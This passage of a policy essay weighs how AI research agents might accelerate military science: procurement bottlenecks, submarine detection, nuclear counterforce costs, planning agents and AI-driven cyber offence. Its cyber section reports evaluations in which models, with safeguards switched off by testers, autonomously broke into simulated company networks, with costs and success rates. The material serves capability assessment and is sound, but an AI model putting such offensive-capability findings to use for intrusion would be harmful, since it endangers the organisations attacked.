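Procurement can delay a design that already works. *Escape Velocity*, Lin and Stewart's report on a workshop of American officials, laboratory leaders and technology executives, concludes that coordination is the main constraint on AI-driven discovery, ahead of physics or even funding. Budgets, purchasing rules and technology run on different cycles that often conflict. A laboratory may have a prototype in March but no buyer with money for it until the following year.

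Testing is easier to cut than a production line, but cutting it does not make the weapon ready sooner. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reports a watchdog's finding that, after workforce reductions, weapons reached troops with undocumented shortfalls in effectiveness, suitability and survivability. Such a programme is faster on paper, but it leaves the remaining testing to the soldiers who receive the weapon.

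Using AI requires staff who can judge whether a use is acceptable. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office that oversees the American military's responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, four years after it received the task. An understaffed office can delay projects that wait for its approval, and projects that don't wait go ahead with less scrutiny.

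The formula is also limited because it treats the slow steps as fixed, and agents may shorten those too. Lin and Stewart describe a project in which agents designed components for prototype flight vehicles and human engineers checked the designs. Officials from the US Department of Energy told the workshop that production time had fallen from years to months. This claim comes from a briefing about prototypes, without a published comparison, so it is weak evidence about a full production line. Still, if the other steps in the drone programme became twice as fast, the version with 20% research would take 4.2 years instead of 8.2, whereas making research instant would only reduce the total to 8 years.

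The formula also covers only one programme at a time. Suppose a test range can handle five designs a year and laboratories used to send it four. If agents raise the number to forty, the range can still test only five, but the army can now pick the five most promising. Cheaper research gives the army better weapons, though not sooner, and a measure of speed alone would not capture this gain.

Some results need hardly any slow steps before they can be used. A state that finds a faster way to break a cipher needs no factory and few trained users, and it can easily test the method on messages it has encrypted itself. Both the odds and the formula favour agents in such cases. An analyst who expects sudden effects from research agents should look at mathematics and software long before submarines and warheads.

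### The case for compressing decades into years

Some leaders of AI companies predict or aim for a roughly tenfold speedup in research. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, quotes a prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI will fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten. Pruet and colleagues quote Microsoft's chief executive, who wants to fit the next 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25.

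The best support for such predictions is that similar advances have already happened. Generous and colleagues ask what a careful analyst would have forecast in 2010 or 2015 from the rate of progress at the time. Between 1994 and 2016, accuracy on the hardest problems in a protein structure prediction competition rose from about 14% to 32%. At that pace, it would have reached AlphaFold's level in the 2070s. The weather model FourCastNet reportedly runs 45,000 times faster than traditional simulation, a speedup that faster computers alone would not have achieved until about 2045. In materials science, researchers had been finding about 2,500 new stable structures a year when an AI system added nearly 400,000, about 160 years' worth at that rate.

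An analyst who trusted the trend would have been wrong by decades in all three fields. That is a strong reason to distrust forecasts of slow progress based only on past rates. These cases are weaker evidence about research agents, because people chose the problems and built specialised tools for them.

The size of the jump also depends on what one counts. Most of the 400,000 materials are computer predictions, and a chemist still has to make a material and find a use for it. Demis Hassabis, whom Blekhman also quotes, describes AlphaFold's output as "a billion years of PhD time done in one year". That is five years for each of its 200 million predicted structures, but no university would have paid students to work out most of them. Multiplying the output by the old price measures how much cheaper one step has become, but not how much sooner a patient gets a drug.

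General-purpose agents might add something that these tools could not, by combining ideas that people would have combined late or never. Generous and colleagues cite research by Sourati and Evans on important materials innovations. When several human connections separated the people who understood the different parts of an innovation, discovery was more than 50% slower on average, and in some cases it took over a decade longer. A model that has read the literature on each part doesn't need those people to meet, so the expected gain would be largest in fields with many isolated specialists.

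Optimists can point out that the slow steps in the bottleneck formula don't have to stay slow, because a better choice of experiment can remove some tests and a design that is easy to manufacture can shorten production. Pruet and colleagues warn that defence institutions are unprepared for "a century of military science occurring every decade", but they say that nobody can yet make a sound projection.

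### The case for slow adoption

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the best-known opposing view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed economies, but over decades. They separate invention (a new AI method), innovation (a product that uses it), adoption (a decision to use the product) and diffusion (the spread of its use through society). They argue that faster invention does little for the economy if the later stages don't also speed up.

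Electricity is the main example. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power had little visible effect on productivity. Factory owners who only switched to electric power gained little. The large gains came after owners rebuilt factories around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and organised workers. In terms of the formula, they had to change the steps that made up 1 − *f*.

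Safety slows adoption further where mistakes can cause serious harm. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so the tool was partly detecting that a doctor had spotted the infection. Developers of self-driving cars needed more than two decades because each round of learning on real roads had to be safe, whereas the program AlphaZero taught itself chess in hours by playing against itself.

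Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish between having a tool and using it heavily. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Those figures are out of date, but a ministry that counts software licences today can still mistake access for heavy use. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they maintain that their argument would hold even if AI systems began to improve themselves, because benefits and risks arise when people deploy a system. Self-improvement would speed up invention, but the later stages, including deployment, would still have to follow.

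In reply, oliviahelens accepts in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that the effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. The slow start of electricity can't settle the matter, because an agent could perhaps help redesign the factory, which a dynamo could not. The objection is fair, although the agent would still need someone with the authority to move the machines.

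The Knight First Amendment Institute essay explicitly excludes military AI, so its argument doesn't automatically extend to weapons. An army at war may also accept failures that no hospital would. Richard Danzig, the former Navy secretary, gives separate reasons to expect delay in ChinaTalk's July 2025 interview *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*. He points out that competition eliminates companies that fail to adapt, but nobody starts a rival navy, so the existing services have to reform themselves. Each service gives the most weight to its own domain when it sets budgets and promotes officers. Too few senior people understand AI in depth, and many people at US Cyber Command stay only two or three years before returning to their old careers.

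Organisations also tend to use a new technology for what they already do. When the personal computer appeared, Danzig's law firm thought it would be great for word processing. His interviewer Teddy Collins, who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, often heard officials say that AI might speed up some well-defined process by 30% within 18 months. If that process takes a tenth of a ten-year programme, the speed-up saves less than three months.

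Danzig still thinks AI is likely to have large effects. He compares them to those of the change from feudalism to capitalism, which took two centuries, and thinks AI's could take less than a decade. He wants the Pentagon to hurry because the first to adopt a capability gains a significant but short-lived advantage. He describes obstacles that leaders could remove, so a country with determined leaders might field new technology much sooner than its record suggests.

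### Better predictions from flawed theories

Narayanan and Kapoor's *Could AI slow science?* raises a different objection, about research itself. Scientists published about 500 times as many papers in 2015 as in 1900, while the rate of breakthroughs seems to have stayed flat or fallen. In 1970, about 90% of the discoveries that won Nobel prizes dated from the previous 20 years, but by 2015 only about half did. Each such measure has flaws, and prize committees, for example, may simply have become slower, but several measures suggest the same trend.

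One possible cause is that scientists can read only so much. As papers multiply, readers stay with work that is already famous, and unfamiliar ideas are less likely to be noticed. If so, attention is the bottleneck, and agents that write more papers will make it worse. Agents can also multiply mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor count more than 600 papers in 30 fields with errors in their use of machine learning, most of which predate the current language models.

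They also warn that accurate predictions can lead people to keep believing a wrong theory. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe corrected their errors by adding epicycles, small extra circles in each planet's path, and their forecasts became very good. The theory with the Sun at the centre won because it was far simpler, and it would not have won on accuracy alone. More recently, Vafa and colleagues trained a model on 10 million planetary orbits, and it predicted orbits extremely well without recovering the law of gravity.

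This becomes a problem when a theory has to cover something new. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* gives the example of the equations of electromagnetism, which implied low-frequency waves that nobody had yet detected and later made radio possible. A system trained on the measurements available at the time might have predicted all of them without discovering radio. The essay calls this danger "hypernormal science", in which predictions keep improving while researchers lose the ability to ask new kinds of questions.

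How much this warning matters depends on what the research is for. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that weather forecasters and people who make new materials may care more about outcomes than understanding. The same is true of most military engineering, where a battery that lasts is useful even if nobody can explain how the additive works. The warning matters more for a sensor that must work against an enemy who changes tactics, because a model without the right theory may fail just outside the conditions in its training data. It matters most for discoveries that open a new field.

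A commenter objected that the essay, published in July 2025, describes the language models of that summer, while the leaders of AI companies are talking about much more capable systems. The proofs that agents produced unaided in 2026 partly support this objection, since those agents did more than fit curves to data. But mathematicians had already posed the problems, so the proofs don't show whether agents can find the questions that start a new field.

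### Measurements that would separate the two views

Pruet and colleagues note that there are very few measurements of AI's effect on science. Much of the disagreement is about quantities that a ministry or research funder could collect data on.

The share of time that research takes, *f*, is probably the easiest to estimate. An analyst could take fifty finished programmes and use their records to assign each month to research, testing, waiting for money, production or training. Repeating this for programmes that began after agents arrived would show which steps had shrunk. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the research phase will get shorter but the total will barely change, whereas the optimists expect the later steps to shrink as well.

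To test the Los Alamos argument, evaluators could give agents and human experts the same set of unsolved problems whose answers are cheap to check, record every attempt and its price, and measure how successes grow as attempts rise from a thousand to a million. Continued growth would mean that making huge numbers of attempts works, but if successes level off early, that would mean the agents are repeating themselves and the break-even odds assume distinct attempts that nobody can buy. Generous and colleagues admit that no theory predicts what 100,000 agents could achieve on these problems, and they want the national laboratories to run the agents and find out.

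For slower sciences, the useful figure is the cost of each result confirmed by an independent group, including all failed attempts and checks. A count of candidate materials or draft papers would support optimistic estimates even if they were wrong, because agents produce both easily. Surveys of adoption should likewise record hours of use and whether the work was important.

It is harder to measure whether agents are helping a field understand anything. Evaluators can test a model's predictions under conditions far from its training data and see whether other groups take up the questions a result raises. Narayanan and Kapoor would judge each research tool by the time it saves and by its effects on the user's understanding and on the field as a whole. Some of these assessments will take years because the importance of a discovery often becomes clear only later.

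Comparisons over time can also mislead because laboratories that adopt agents early may have been faster to begin with. A funder could address this by randomly choosing half of a group of similar laboratories to get access a year before the rest. Major weapons programmes are too few and too different for such a trial. For them, the best available evidence may be the time between a successful prototype and the first unit trained to use the weapon. A defence ministry should already have those dates.

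## Weapons, sensors and military planning

Armed forces could use research agents to look for new materials, detect submarines, break codes, improve drone batteries, simulate and design equipment, analyse intelligence and plan operations. Military use of AI agents is furthest along in analysis and planning, although most of that work is not research. There is much less evidence of agents making the scientific breakthroughs that would change the military balance most.

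Pruet and colleagues list four possible breakthroughs of this kind: coatings that absorb radar or infrared, sensors that find submarines without sound, new ways to break encryption, and denser batteries for uncrewed craft. Scientists are working on all four, and Pruet and colleagues think at least some progress is likely in the next few decades. They don't report that AI has achieved any of them yet.

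### Materials, codes, batteries and simulations

A coating that absorbs radar makes an aircraft or ship harder to detect. This helps the country that owns it, but other countries get less warning of an attack and may start to doubt that their nuclear forces would survive one. It is still conjecture that research agents could develop a better stealth coating. AI has predicted nearly 400,000 stable crystal structures, but a prediction that a crystal is stable does not show that it absorbs radar, survives rain at high speed or sticks to a wing.

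Materials research can also change the military balance by ending a country's dependence on a supplier. Pruet and colleagues mention current efforts to use AI to produce rare earths more efficiently and to find substitutes for them. Their precedent is the Haber-Bosch process, which let Germany make explosives with less natural saltpetre. A country that no longer needs a rival's minerals is harder to pressure, even if nobody involved in the research thought about weapons.

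Codebreaking might give the least warning. The proofs that agents produced in 2026 don't break any cipher, but a state that broke an important one would try to hide it, so public evidence is a poor guide. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, discovered how to exchange secret messages without first sharing a key (public-key cryptography) years before the method appeared in the open literature, and kept the discovery secret.

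Defenders have had a long time to prepare for quantum codebreaking. The algorithm that makes it possible dates from 1994, but it needs a powerful quantum computer. The American standards institute announced its competition for replacement ciphers about two decades after the algorithm appeared. If an agent found an equally good method for ordinary computers, the agent's owner could use it at once, even on messages it had already intercepted and stored. Pruet and colleagues also worry about forged messages, because a government that can't trust its communications may misread a crisis.

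The effects of more energy-dense batteries on drones are easier to predict, but it is still a guess that agents will find such batteries much sooner than chemists would.

Agents already do some simulation work. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of a Breaking Defense report, specialists traditionally spend weeks coding a military simulation scenario that agents can build in hours. A scenario that runs without errors can still be wrong about how far a missile flies or how an enemy reacts, so military staff also have to compare it with exercises or real operations. Simulation is one part of systems engineering, the work of making thousands of components function together. The best evidence of agents doing systems engineering is still the Energy Department's account of prototype flight vehicles, which came without a published comparison.

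### Programmes in the United States, China and NATO

Official American documents mostly describe the adoption of existing models. In December 2025 the Secretary of War launched GenAI.mil, a platform that initially offered Google's Gemini, and told all personnel to build it into their work immediately. A department-wide AI strategy followed in January 2026. In June, a presidential memorandum ordered annual reviews to keep the safeguards for autonomous weapons up to date with AI.

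*From Data to Victory* (Grossman and Goldman, 2026), an article in the US military's journal *Joint Force Quarterly*, criticises the January strategy for concentrating on the most powerful models. It argues that a "good enough" model in the right military system is worth more than a better one still in a laboratory. Goldman works at the National Security Agency, so this criticism comes partly from inside the government.

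The national laboratories' work is closer to actual research. In 2025, researchers at Los Alamos proposed running huge numbers of agents on military problems whose answers are easy to check. Private companies supply much of the AI for such work. Pruet and colleagues put the 2025 US defence budget for research, development and testing at about $140 billion, while private investment in AI in the United States had passed $100 billion the year before. The laboratories can therefore draw on a civilian effort comparable in size to the government's own.

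China's programmes are harder to assess. Horowitz (2026), a former Pentagon official, told a US congressional commission about China's uncrewed undersea vehicles and its Transparent Oceans initiative to observe the seas. He called his conclusions tentative because so little information is public. The Guardian reports a series of announcements about submarine detection, most from China and many speculative. Governments have reasons both to exaggerate such work and to conceal it, so neither an announcement nor the lack of one is strong evidence.

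NATO's Science and Technology Organization studies how long advances in different fields are likely to take. According to Pruet and colleagues, it emphasises that AI could disrupt these timescales, but the uncertainty is too large to put numbers on the change. *Strategic competition in the age of AI*, a 2024 study that Britain commissioned from the research institute RAND, lists the offence-defence balance, escalation and the stability of nuclear deterrence among its concerns. Britain has a particular interest in the stability of deterrence because all its nuclear weapons are on submarines.

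### Finding submarines

Nuclear deterrence depends on a second strike, which is retaliation by forces that survive the first attack. Submarines with ballistic missiles are usually the hardest of these forces to find. Three NATO countries and Russia rely heavily on them.

Pruet and colleagues ask readers to imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast. Ten years at that rate would bring a century of progress, so in 2040 navies would have the science otherwise expected in 2130. The last of the twelve Columbia-class submarines that the United States plans would not yet have deployed, but undersea sensing would already be fifty years ahead of what its designers had to expect by the end of its service life.

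This shows how badly a long procurement programme could go wrong, but it isn't evidence that the programme will, because the factor of ten is an assumption. Sensors would also still have to be deployed at sea, and a century of research may not solve the problem if physics makes it impossible.

Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who study AI and nuclear deterrence, explained in an interview with 80,000 Hours why submarines are hard to detect. Seawater blocks almost all radio and radar waves. Low-frequency sound travels far, but the ocean distorts it, and shipping adds more noise every year. Modern nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) reports that warming is shortening the range of acoustic detection in most of the areas studied.

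AI might help detect submarines by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors, satellites and underwater drones. A discovery in materials could also help, for example by improving the magnetic sensors. Superconducting sensors can detect the tiny disturbances that a metal hull makes in the Earth's magnetic field, but they need extreme cold. A superconductor that worked at higher temperatures would make them much easier to deploy. AI shows promise in the search for one, but Pruet and colleagues knew of no confirmed breakthrough in February 2026.

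At a distance, the magnetic disturbance from a submarine's hull weakens with the cube of the range, so a sensor that is a thousand times more sensitive reaches only ten times as far. If an existing sensor detects a submarine at half a kilometre, the improved one would detect it at five kilometres and cover about 79 square kilometres. A navy would need at least 127,000 of these sensors to cover ten million square kilometres of ocean. This estimate favours the sensor by leaving out natural magnetic noise, which a more sensitive instrument also picks up.

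In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, the most thorough recent assessment, Sanchez (2026) examined whether quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI could make submarines easier to detect. He found that only AI applied to passive sonar, which listens without sending out sound, can improve detection, and that the improvement is incremental. In the abstract of a talk at MIT, he explains that quantum and advanced acoustic sensors don't address what currently limits detection. Satellites and LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses, would need advances far beyond what looks plausible. Sanchez considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. He judges the AI methods by the unclassified literature, so he could have missed a secret advance.

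Other writers expect submarines to become easier to track. The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* treats uncrewed vessels that can track American missile submarines as inevitable. Its argument depends on better propulsion, energy storage and sonar, which developers are still working on. The battery company's research could matter here too, since most underwater drones have little endurance. An article in Asia Times suggests that AI could make submarine hunting predictive rather than reactive, and the oceans far more transparent by the 2030s. I give more weight to Sanchez, who examined whether each technology would work, but his argument can't rule out a method that nobody has thought of yet.

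Submarines have been temporarily vulnerable before. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than its own and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. American submarines have direct access to two oceans, and Stefanick (2025), a specialist in submarine detection, thinks hunting them would take enormous military spending with a highly uncertain outcome. A breakthrough in detection might therefore endanger one country's submarines but not another's.

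### The cost of defeating a second strike

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that cheaper engineering could threaten deterrence even without a new principle of detection. To disarm a nuclear rival, a state would have to find the rival's submarines and mobile launchers, destroy its silos, stop it from launching on warning, intercept any missiles that survived, and overcome the taboo against using nuclear weapons. Pimpale thinks these conditions have protected deterrence because they cost too much to meet, not because they are physically impossible.

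Pimpale compares the two sides with a cost-exchange ratio, which is what one side must spend to offset each dollar the other side spends on weapons. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the missiles' owner can afford to build more than the other side can stop. Pimpale argues that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten. If only one country had that AI, it could build satellites and interceptors faster than its rival could afford to replace the missiles they countered.

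However, his example needs a much larger change. He reverses the ratio by supposing that the interceptor's price falls a hundredfold, from $10 million to $100,000. A tenfold fall would only bring it to $1 million, the same price as the missile.

The figures he gives make the tenfold fall in cost doubtful. They come from the accounts of two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development takes 28–48% of their spending, and overheads such as finance, legal work and sales take 21–22%. The remaining 31–51% is the cost of revenues, which includes technicians, production engineers, materials and purchased components. Even if research, development and overheads cost nothing, the companies' total costs would fall by a factor of only about two to three (between 1/0.51 and 1/0.31). The $10 million interceptor would still cost between $3.1 million and $5.1 million.

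To reach a tenfold fall, the companies would also have to cut the cost of revenues by 68% in the better case and 80% in the worse one. Pimpale replies that the cost of revenues includes research labour too. Some of it pays for white-collar production work, and suppliers include their own research in the price of components. His example is the star tracker, a device that measures which way a satellite is pointing. It can cost more than $100,000, although its physical parts may cost only a few thousand. Most of the rest pays for research and for tests that prove it will work in space, and the maker has to recover those costs from a small number of sales.

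The reply is good, and it means that two to three is not a strict upper limit. But a project as large as Pimpale imagines would lower the price of components even without AI. Suppose a star tracker contains $5,000 of parts and took $9.5 million to research and test. If the maker sells 100 of them, each has to cost $100,000. If it sells 10,000, each costs $5,950, and making the research and testing free would save only another $950. A rival that ordered in bulk would get most of the same saving.

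The companies' accounts may also exaggerate the gain because a young launch company that is still designing rockets spends heavily on research compared with production. A country that built tens of thousands of identical interceptors would spend much more of its money on materials, factories and launches.

Pimpale also assumes that the rival's costs stay the same. If the leader's costs fall tenfold but the rival's fall fivefold with slightly older models, the ratio improves only twofold. In a longer essay, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale expects Russia to use open models several years behind the best, so its costs would presumably fall as well. His argument therefore depends on the leader keeping a large lead.

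### Why low prices would not be enough

Much of the case depends on missile defence, because an attacker can tolerate an imperfect first strike only if it can stop the weapons that survive. By Pimpale's figures, the United States has 44 interceptors for this purpose, each with a 55% chance of success. If four were fired at a warhead and their chances of success were independent, the warhead would have a 4% chance of getting through. Winter-Levy says that one submarine could carry up to 200 warheads. Firing four interceptors at each would take 800 interceptors and still let about eight warheads through on average. The shots are also unlikely to be independent, since a decoy that works against one interceptor may work against them all.

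Pimpale proposes building thousands of ground-based interceptors and about 100,000 in space. Satellites in low orbit keep moving, so most of the space-based interceptors would be over the wrong part of the world at any given moment. Cheap production would make it easier to build that many, but it would not by itself enable interceptors to tell warheads from decoys.

The search for submarines has to be almost perfect as well. If a navy has a 95% chance of finding each of five submarines at sea, and the chances are independent, it has only a 77% chance of finding all five. It also has to know where all five are at the same moment. Pimpale would use radar satellites, LiDAR and underwater drones, but Sanchez's work casts doubt on the satellites, and the drones can't operate for long.

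A country would also try to keep its submarines from being detected. Winter-Levy points out that it can jam sensors or play recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. Russia and China can protect their submarines in waters close to home with sensor networks of their own. Pimpale expects the country with better AI to overcome such countermeasures faster than its rival can invent them, but recordings and loudspeakers are cheap, so hiding a submarine may still cost less than finding one.

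Testing is perhaps the hardest part to speed up. Pimpale acknowledges that even infinitely capable AI would eventually have to wait for people to run experiments. Engineers can test an interceptor against a target missile, but no government can rehearse a disarming strike against a rival's whole arsenal. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system's output that gave the locations of all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The output would have to be right the first time it was used, and an error could lead to the destruction of cities.

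Together, these objections make Pimpale's estimate of two to five years from a sufficient AI lead to a working capability look far too short. Some danger remains, because governments may act on their fears. Pimpale expects worried powers to build more weapons, give themselves less time to decide and rely more on launching at the first warning. Those reactions could cause an accidental war even if the disarming strike would never have worked.

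Horowitz (2026) suggests that the more confident nuclear-armed states are in their second-strike capability, the less likely they are to adopt AI in ways that could cause escalation at machine speed. A government that wants its rivals to use AI cautiously therefore has some reason to let them believe that their own submarines are safe. Governments that fear falling behind in AI might also consider attacking a rival's AI industry.

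### RAND's four competitions

Research agents could also affect conventional war, mainly by making good equipment cheaper to design. In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (2026), Burdette and colleagues at RAND examine the competitions between quantity and quality, hiding and finding, centralised and decentralised command, and cyber offence and cyber defence. They conclude that the US military should look for ways to use AI to support mass, deception, mission command and cyber resilience.

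The argument for more weapons over better ones uses Lanchester's square law, a model of battles in which every weapon can fire at every enemy. In this model, a side's fighting strength is the quality of its weapons multiplied by the square of their number. ScienceBlog's *Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes RAND's example of 300 aircraft against 950 cheaper drones, where each aircraft is nine times as lethal as a drone. The aircraft have a strength of 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones have 950², or 902,500, so the drones win with about 300 left.

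The result is important because of cost. RAND estimates that China's crewed J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58, so 950 of these drones would cost about the same as 202 J-20s. The winning side could therefore have more aircraft and still spend less. The model is less convincing when the drones can't all reach the battle, for example because they lack range or because the enemy has destroyed their airfields.

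A technology doesn't have to be new to have this effect. Grossman and Goldman describe Ukrainian drones that use an image model to lock onto a target, so jamming the operator's signal no longer stops them. Expensive weapons have had similar systems since the 1970s. Ukraine was using the cheap version in 2024, but by 2025 Russia had regained an advantage with drones controlled through fibre-optic cables, which nobody can jam.

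RAND expects AI to help those who hide as well as those who search. A commander could use it to coordinate decoys, create false radio traffic and move troops when no satellite is overhead. Combining data from many sensors is also NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case quickly, though an approximate answer is often good enough for a searcher. A more basic limit is that computing cannot recover information the sensors never collected.

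RAND doesn't expect AI to favour fully centralised command, because front-line units and headquarters each know things the other doesn't. It expects mission command to survive, with senior leaders setting the aims and local units choosing how to achieve them. In cyber conflict, AI could help defenders most by removing flaws from software before anyone uses it.

These arguments concern AI in general, and most of the gains would come from machines in the field. Research agents could make the robots cheaper to design and the decoys more convincing. RAND's conclusions also depend on whether the armed forces will accept losing large numbers of cheap machines, which research can't determine.

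### Intelligence analysis and forecasting

Intelligence agencies collect far more material than their staff can read. Grossman and Goldman report that American agencies and forces are applying AI to products such as summaries, threat assessments, warnings and strategic assessments. Faster processing can be valuable even without deep reasoning. In Iraq, a National Security Agency programme that began in 2007 combined intercepted signals with satellite images and reports from raids. It cut the time information took to reach troops from days or weeks to hours or even minutes.

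Forecasting contests offer a better test of judgment, because forecasts can be checked against what happens. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI bots on the forecasting platform Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which is almost no evidence that either team was better (p = 0.935). The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026.

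Four of the ten professionals individually finished above every bot. A team of all 274 bots did far worse than the ten best bots and trailed the professionals by about 12 points, so an agency can't get good forecasts just by averaging every model it can find. On a different benchmark, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* also finds the best models roughly level with elite human forecasters.

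The evidence from forecasting contests is stronger than the evidence for most military uses of AI. An agency could ask a good forecasting bot for forecasts on a thousand questions every morning, which no team of ten people could provide. But contest questions have clear answers that everyone eventually learns, and usually nobody is trying to deceive the forecasters. An analyst who asks whether a rival has moved its missiles may never find out, and the rival may have planted some of the evidence.

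Pruet and colleagues also raise the possibility that AI could infer secrets instead of stealing them. They distinguish social secrets, such as what ministers said in a private meeting, from technological secrets, such as a trick of physics that makes a weapon work. An AI system might guess social secrets from patterns in people's behaviour, and a research agent might rediscover technological secrets from public science. Nobody has shown that current models can do this reliably. If they could, a country might lose a technological secret without a spy or leak, and its government might not notice.

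### Planning and targeting

Armed forces are already using agents to plan operations. The US commands for the Pacific and Europe have them through Thunderforge, a programme run by the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit. *Media Monitor* reports that planning teams completed mission analysis 36% faster in an independent test, with results at least as good as those of control groups. The coverage promoted an e-book from Scale AI, a company with an interest in such tools, and doesn't name the organisation that ran the test. Mission analysis is also only one step in planning. If it takes up a quarter of the total planning time, making it 36% shorter reduces that total by 9%.

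*Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that AI now shortens decisions from days to minutes and that American commands should move to smaller staffs. Tucker's *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (June 2026) reports on a tool for choosing targets, along with concerns about the power and governance of such agents. The speed in the headline is an aim, and it doesn't show whether the options are lawful, accurate or useful.

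Checking targets can become the bottleneck. If a tool offers a hundred targets in a minute and one officer needs ten minutes to examine each, the checks take almost 17 hours. A commander can then assign more officers, consider fewer targets or accept less careful checks. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that critics raised this concern at a hearing in September.

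Agents might also plan further ahead than people can. Pruet and colleagues describe military traps, in which a move looks attractive unless someone works out its consequences several decisions ahead. For example, an army might shorten its supply line by moving its fuel forward, but make every later advance depend on one bridge. Planners who look three decisions ahead could miss a danger that appears at the fifth, and an enemy whose agents look six ahead can set such traps deliberately.

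In theory, a little more computing power could suddenly make a large difference once it lets one side plan more steps ahead than a typical trap takes. This idea comes from reasoning about sequences of decisions, and there is no public evidence yet that it works in war. Real commanders have incomplete information, and each extra step in a plan adds another chance for something unexpected to happen. Armed forces could test the idea in war games by giving two staffs equal forces but planning agents that look different numbers of steps ahead, then counting how often the side that looks further ahead sets a trap that works.

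## Cyber attack and defence

Finding flaws in software is probably the expert research that agents have automated furthest. The work is wholly digital, so an agent never has to wait for a physical experiment or a technician. The results are also quick to check, because an agent can test whether an input makes a program misbehave by running a copy of the program on an isolated machine. Even an unreliable agent can therefore be useful, as in mathematics.

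Much of the code that agents could search for flaws is also public. As Techzine explains, anyone can read open-source code, whereas anyone studying a closed program has to reconstruct its code from the finished product and may make mistakes. Linux, the open-source operating system on most large servers, is therefore an obvious place to search.

AI models don't seem to need special training to gain cyber skills. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, sees these skills increasingly as a by-product of general gains in autonomy and programming, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The gains have also come faster than AISI expected. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon for cyber tasks was doubling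 every eight months, and that by February it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. The time horizon would grow about 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and about 5.9-fold at the second.

### Attacks on a simulated company

AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to take over. One of them, The Last Ones, represents a small, weakly defended company and takes 32 steps to complete. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. AISI reported that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model averaged 16. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts and also beat a simulated industrial control system in 3 of 10.

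AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that advises British organisations on security. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the hardest, Zero Energy, as a company network whose designers analysed the likely threats, reviewed its security and did not deliberately leave a way in. A model that got through had to find weaknesses the designers had missed, which is much closer to research than exploiting weaknesses left on purpose.

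AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models solved Zero Energy in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168, and its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

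Twelve successes in a row would have less than a 5% chance of happening if the model's true success rate on this network were below 78%. But all the runs used one network, so we can't infer from them how often the model would succeed against others.

According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, so the result does not measure what a customer could do with the public version. A setup error also gave the models extra access at the start, and these runs do not show how often they would have succeeded without it.

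The lack of a security team may matter most. If defenders had a 20% chance each hour of noticing an intruder and shutting it out, a five-hour attack would succeed about 33% of the time instead of every time. At $168 a run, an attacker could easily afford to try again, and three independent attempts would have about a 70% chance of succeeding at least once. The attempts would not be independent if the defenders learned from the first one, as a good team would.

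The NCSC called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability", according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. It told organisations to connect fewer systems to the internet and install patches within hours. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* addresses that warning to all organisations, not just those with valuable secrets.

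### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

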